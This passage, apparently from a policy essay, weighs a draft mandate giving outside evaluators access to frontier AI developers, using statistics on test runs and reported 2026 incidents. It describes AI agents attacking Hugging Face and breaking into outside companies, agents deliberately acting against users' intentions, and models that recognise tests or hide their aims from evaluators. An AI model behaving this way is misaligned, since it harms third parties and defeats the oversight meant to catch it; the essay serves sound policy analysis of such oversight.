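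A cheaper plan would use 2,995 runs for each of the two most dangerous scenarios and 299 for each of the other eight. That comes to 8,382 runs, with 25 running at once, and would cost about $84,000. An access requirement could specify that capacity and the length of the window.

An evaluator who sees one failure needs about 4,740 runs in total, with no other failures, to rule out a failure rate above 0.1%. Because a single failure increases the number of runs needed, the budget should include some spare runs.

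The runs also have to be independent, and they often aren't. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 30 tasks ten times and sees no failures. If the task almost entirely determines whether the model fails, repeating it adds little, and the 300 runs provide about as much evidence as 30. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 9.5%. Evaluators should vary the tasks as much as they can, which adds more to the preparation work than to the computing power needed.

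Even a 0.1% failure rate may not be reassuring, because if companies give a model a million tasks a day like those in the test, it would fail a thousand times a day. Drug trials have a similar limit. Pivotal trials usually have no more than about 3,000 patients, so a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear. But a sponsor would usually need years to recruit another 27,000 patients, while a developer could supply another 27,000 runs in weeks if it set aside the computers.

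### Testing the draft on the Hugging Face investigation

METR got much of what the draft requires in its 2026 investigation at OpenAI. OpenAI provided raw chains of thought, free computing power and higher rate limits, and METR disclosed how the redactions affected its conclusions. But the draft would have changed the investigation in three significant ways.

The investigators couldn't run the model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes it as a highly capable research model used only inside the company. After it attacked another company, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and stopped even its own researchers from using it. That was sensible, but it kept the investigators from finding out what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances, which was one of the main questions on METR's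 July list. The draft would have required OpenAI to keep a working copy on isolated computers for the investigators.

METR's investigators also had only part of the evidence. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, but the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts. With a numbered list of all the runs, they could have picked a random sample of those they hadn't received and checked it for misbehavior OpenAI hadn't noticed.

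The draft would also have let the investigators ask staff about earlier warnings. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, beginning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. But METR lists the earlier incidents from training and OpenAI's own investigation process as outside its scope. In a September 9 letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access to any information. A published list of refused requests would have answered much of that question.

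The case also exposes a flaw in the draft, which covers only models about to be released. OpenAI was using the research model internally, so the package wouldn't have applied until after the attack, if ever. The package should also apply when a company begins to use a new model widely as an agent on its own systems, and after any serious incident. After an incident, the company should have to keep the logs and keep the model in working order, just as aircraft operators must preserve the wreckage and records after a crash.

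### Testing it on the four-company study

METR's study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 came closer to meeting the draft's requirements. According to The Decoder, the companies shared their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information, and METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the depth of access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The draft would have added little on redactions, because METR's opening statement already covered them.

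Requiring access to complete logs would have added more protection against incomplete records. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months before Anthropic found out. Anthropic discovered the break-ins in July, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. If an evaluator had interviewed its staff in June, even honest staff couldn't have described break-ins they didn't know about, but the evaluator might have found them by searching complete logs.

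The draft's penalty for refusal would have made no difference to these four volunteers, but other developers could no longer have stayed out without being penalized.

METR concluded that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its release. This suggests splitting the required access, so that evaluators could inspect logs and internal results, interview staff and make spot checks throughout the year, and verify the model's identity and test its abilities at each major release. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division, with reviews once or twice a year for things that change slowly and extra reviews for events such as releases. A company that releases five models a year would then explain its procedures to evaluators once or twice instead of five times.

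### What each kind of skeptic would still reject

Someone who suspects hidden danger could accept every item in the package and still doubt the result. Three thousand clean runs put an upper bound on how often the model is likely to misbehave in tests, but a model that recognizes tests may misbehave more often elsewhere, and more runs don't solve that problem. Access to the model's activations might help, but the draft doesn't require it, partly because experiments on its value have had mixed results. An evaluator who finds signs of test awareness should be able to ask for that access.

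The developer might also have a model that it left off the list. To rule this out, auditors would have to account for all of the company's computing power, much as FDA inspectors compare the pills a clinic received with the pills it reported using. Brundage and colleagues consider this technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower levels to take companies' word for it. Such accounting is too much to include in a minimum requirement today, though omitting it leaves a gap.

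The draft would also miss a model that learned to hide its aims before the evaluator first saw it. The easiest remedy, from Apollo's post, is for the evaluator to send a fixed set of tests and for the developer to run them on checkpoints throughout training and return the transcripts. Apollo thinks developers can start piloting this now. A skeptic would still have to trust the developer to run the tests honestly, so spot checks should cover these runs too.

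People who think developers and evaluators exaggerate the danger would object to other parts of the package. The helpful-only model isn't the one customers use, and an evaluator with unlimited control of elicitation can keep changing the instructions until something alarming happens. In a large study, AISI found that clarifying or modifying a model's instructions affected unsanctioned behavior about as much as strategic factors such as incentives did. But stronger incentives also increased unsanctioned behavior on average, and AISI concludes that earlier one-off examples were partly signs of genuine misalignment in those situations.

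Two additions would answer some of these objections. Evaluators should report the released version's results with its normal safeguards alongside the helpful-only results. They should also number and keep every run, including those they don't use. An organization that raises money to study dangerous AI has its own reasons to prefer an alarming finding, so a rule meant to expose selective reporting should apply to it too.

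Someone who doubts that tests can predict real harm at all would still reject the result, because the package makes a simulation easier to examine but can't make it more realistic. For example, a model that breaks into an undefended simulated network might fail against a company with a security team.

### Would a mandate slow releases or protect the largest companies?

Developers have good reason to worry about delay. A window of 20 business days lasts four weeks, but Anthropic published its system cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. If each test had to finish before the next could begin, releases would slow and customers would wait longer for better tools, including those that help defend computer networks.

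But much of the work can happen earlier. Apollo points out that evaluators can assess a training run in progress, and the reviews of logs and staff don't need to coincide with a release. Evaluators could also spend most of their window on an early checkpoint and repeat the main tests on the final model. With 90 simultaneous runs, they could repeat 2,995 two-hour runs in less than three days. Minor updates could get an even shorter check. Some delay would remain, especially if the final model behaved differently from the checkpoint, but in that case a delay is probably worthwhile.

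A shortage of evaluators could cause longer delays. The Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that few organizations could do rigorous and secure assessments. Suppose ten developers each released three major models a year, and each model took one team four weeks to test. A team that worked 48 weeks a year could test twelve models, so three teams could test all thirty. In practice, each test might need separate specialists in hacking, biology and deception, and the releases wouldn't be evenly spaced. The number of people needed would still be manageable, but they would need training and vetting before the mandate took effect.

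The package could also favor large companies, because much of its cost doesn't depend on a developer's size. The package is closest to AAL-2, so a full assessment might cost $1 million or more. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 10% for one that earns $10 million. Large developers also have more lawyers to help shape the standards, and they could push for requirements they already meet.

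A revenue or spending threshold, like those in California's law and the FRONTIER Act, would exempt most small developers. It would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, so a threshold based partly on the model's abilities would be safer. Developers could also pay into a common fund in proportion to the computing power they use for training. This would reduce the burden on smaller companies, and evaluators would no longer depend on payments from the companies they test.

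Independent checks might even help some small developers. Freedman and Hadfield argue that outsiders have no independent way to tell companies with excellent safety practices from mediocre ones. A little-known company with good practices could use a credible evaluation to win customers who would otherwise choose a famous name. This argument is plausible but untested, and Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this kind of verification.

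In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warns that transparency mandates sometimes backfire and yield information of little value. He prefers a narrower focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. His warning applies to the draft's log requirement, since METR's team at OpenAI couldn't read even 1,300 transcripts without help from unreliable AI agents. A numbered list and a random sample would keep the reading manageable. Reporting only critical incidents would mean even less reading, but it would depend on the company noticing them, and Anthropic took months to notice its models' break-ins.

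Thierer also said that incident reporting could expose companies to lawsuits. Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit, replied that a well-designed system would reduce that risk, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. Complete records would help a careful developer do that, but they would also help plaintiffs prove negligence, which may be one reason some companies would resist keeping them.
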